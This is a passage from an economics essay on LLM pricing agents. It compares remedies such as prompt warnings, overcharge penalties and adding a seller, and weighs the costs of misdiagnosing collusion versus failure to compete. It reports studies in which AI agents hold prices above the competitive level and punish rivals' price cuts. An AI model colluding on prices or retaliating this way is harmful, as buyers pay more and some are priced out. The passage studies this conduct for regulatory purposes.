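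| Remedy | Price, profit wording | Price index, profit wording | Price, undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.398 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.24 | 1.453 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 1.432 |
| Random new seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 1.290 |

Changing the task wording alone lowered the price by 0.33, more than either the warning or the penalty did, so reviewing prompts seems worthwhile for this model. But the same change hardly affected gpt-oss-20b's prices, and GPT-4 priced above the static Nash level with either wording. A prompt review would also miss behavior that comes from the model's training. Multiplying all amounts by ten, as Tran and Yu did, is a better check for anchoring because it tests how the agent behaves.

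Garra's penalty follows an earlier model by Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, while fixed fines do not. In each period, the agent's profit falls by

probability of detection × accumulated overcharge

and the probability rises with the market's price index. The agents saw only their reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they recognised the penalty. It averaged 4.7 per cent of gross profit under the profit wording.

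A regulator can apply this kind of penalty without a diagnosis, because it depends on the price and not on how the agents sustain it. But the regulator must know the competitive price, since a regulator that underestimated a firm's costs would penalise the firm for competing normally. The penalty might also have little effect on an agent that sets its price out of habit, regardless of profit.

The new seller had the largest effect, but part of it was ordinary competition, because a third seller lowers the competitive benchmark from 1.47 to about 1.38. Prices were only about 0.06 below that new benchmark. The index of −0.37 exaggerates the gap because the monopoly benchmark is now much closer to the competitive one. Garra calls the results exploratory. Nobody tested how these agents respond to a forced price cut, so it is unclear whether the remedies disrupted punishment or changed prices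 that no threat of punishment was sustaining.

### Whether the mechanism matters

Calvano and colleagues argue for focusing on genuine collusion because firms would soon replace algorithms that optimise badly. The unresponsive pair at 1.78 shows how this might happen. If one owner tried charging 1.62 for a while, that firm's profit would rise by about a tenth and its rival's would fall by about a quarter. The first owner would keep the lower price, and the second would have good reason to look for a better algorithm. In a pair that punishes price cuts, the same trial would start a price war, so the owner would go back to 1.78.

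This argument depends on owners running such trials, and Harrington's managers, satisfied with their higher profits, have little reason to. In Conjeaud's model, even owners who choose their exploration rates carefully do not restore competition. In the meantime, buyers pay the same 1.78, about a fifth more than the static Nash price, and 17 per cent buy neither product, compared with 6 per cent at the Nash price.

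The two diagnoses can also overlap, because agents can punish some price cuts while missing others that would be profitable. For example, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents deterred most one-period cuts but not plans lasting several periods. An owner who tried a brief cut would see it fail and might conclude that the high price was the best available, so prices like these could last for some time.

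Hartline and colleagues would hold sellers to the same standard whether high prices come from collusion or from a failure to compete. They argue that if an algorithm does not optimise given the information it has, something undesirable is happening that regulators may wish to rule out. This standard protects buyers in both cases, but it also makes sellers answerable for pricing badly by mistake.

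In 2021, Dorner thought it was too early to change the law for self-learning agents, although shared pricing algorithms might already justify legislation. One reason for waiting was that learning algorithms faced far harder problems in real markets than in simulations. Language models weaken this argument because firms can deploy them without training them in a particular market. But the evidence of punishment by these models is still thin and comes mainly from GPT-5.2.

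### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

If an authority mistakes a failure to compete for collusion, it may ban retaliation that isn't happening. The unresponsive pair would comply at once and keep charging 1.78. The authority might also punish firms for an error that was costing them money.

The ban could even raise prices elsewhere. Suppose a seller charges 1.78 and a rival, whose costs have fallen, cuts its price to 1.62. The seller would ordinarily cut its own price to about 1.54 to increase its profit, but if it feared appearing to retaliate, it might stay at 1.78, and its customers would pay 0.24 more. Justice Stephen Breyer raised this problem when he asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

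The opposite mistake is to treat collusion as poor learning. An authority that makes it might wait for the owners to replace their algorithms, but owners who tried a price cut would only confirm that the high price is profitable. Requiring more exploration could make things worse by giving patient agents more opportunities to learn how to punish.
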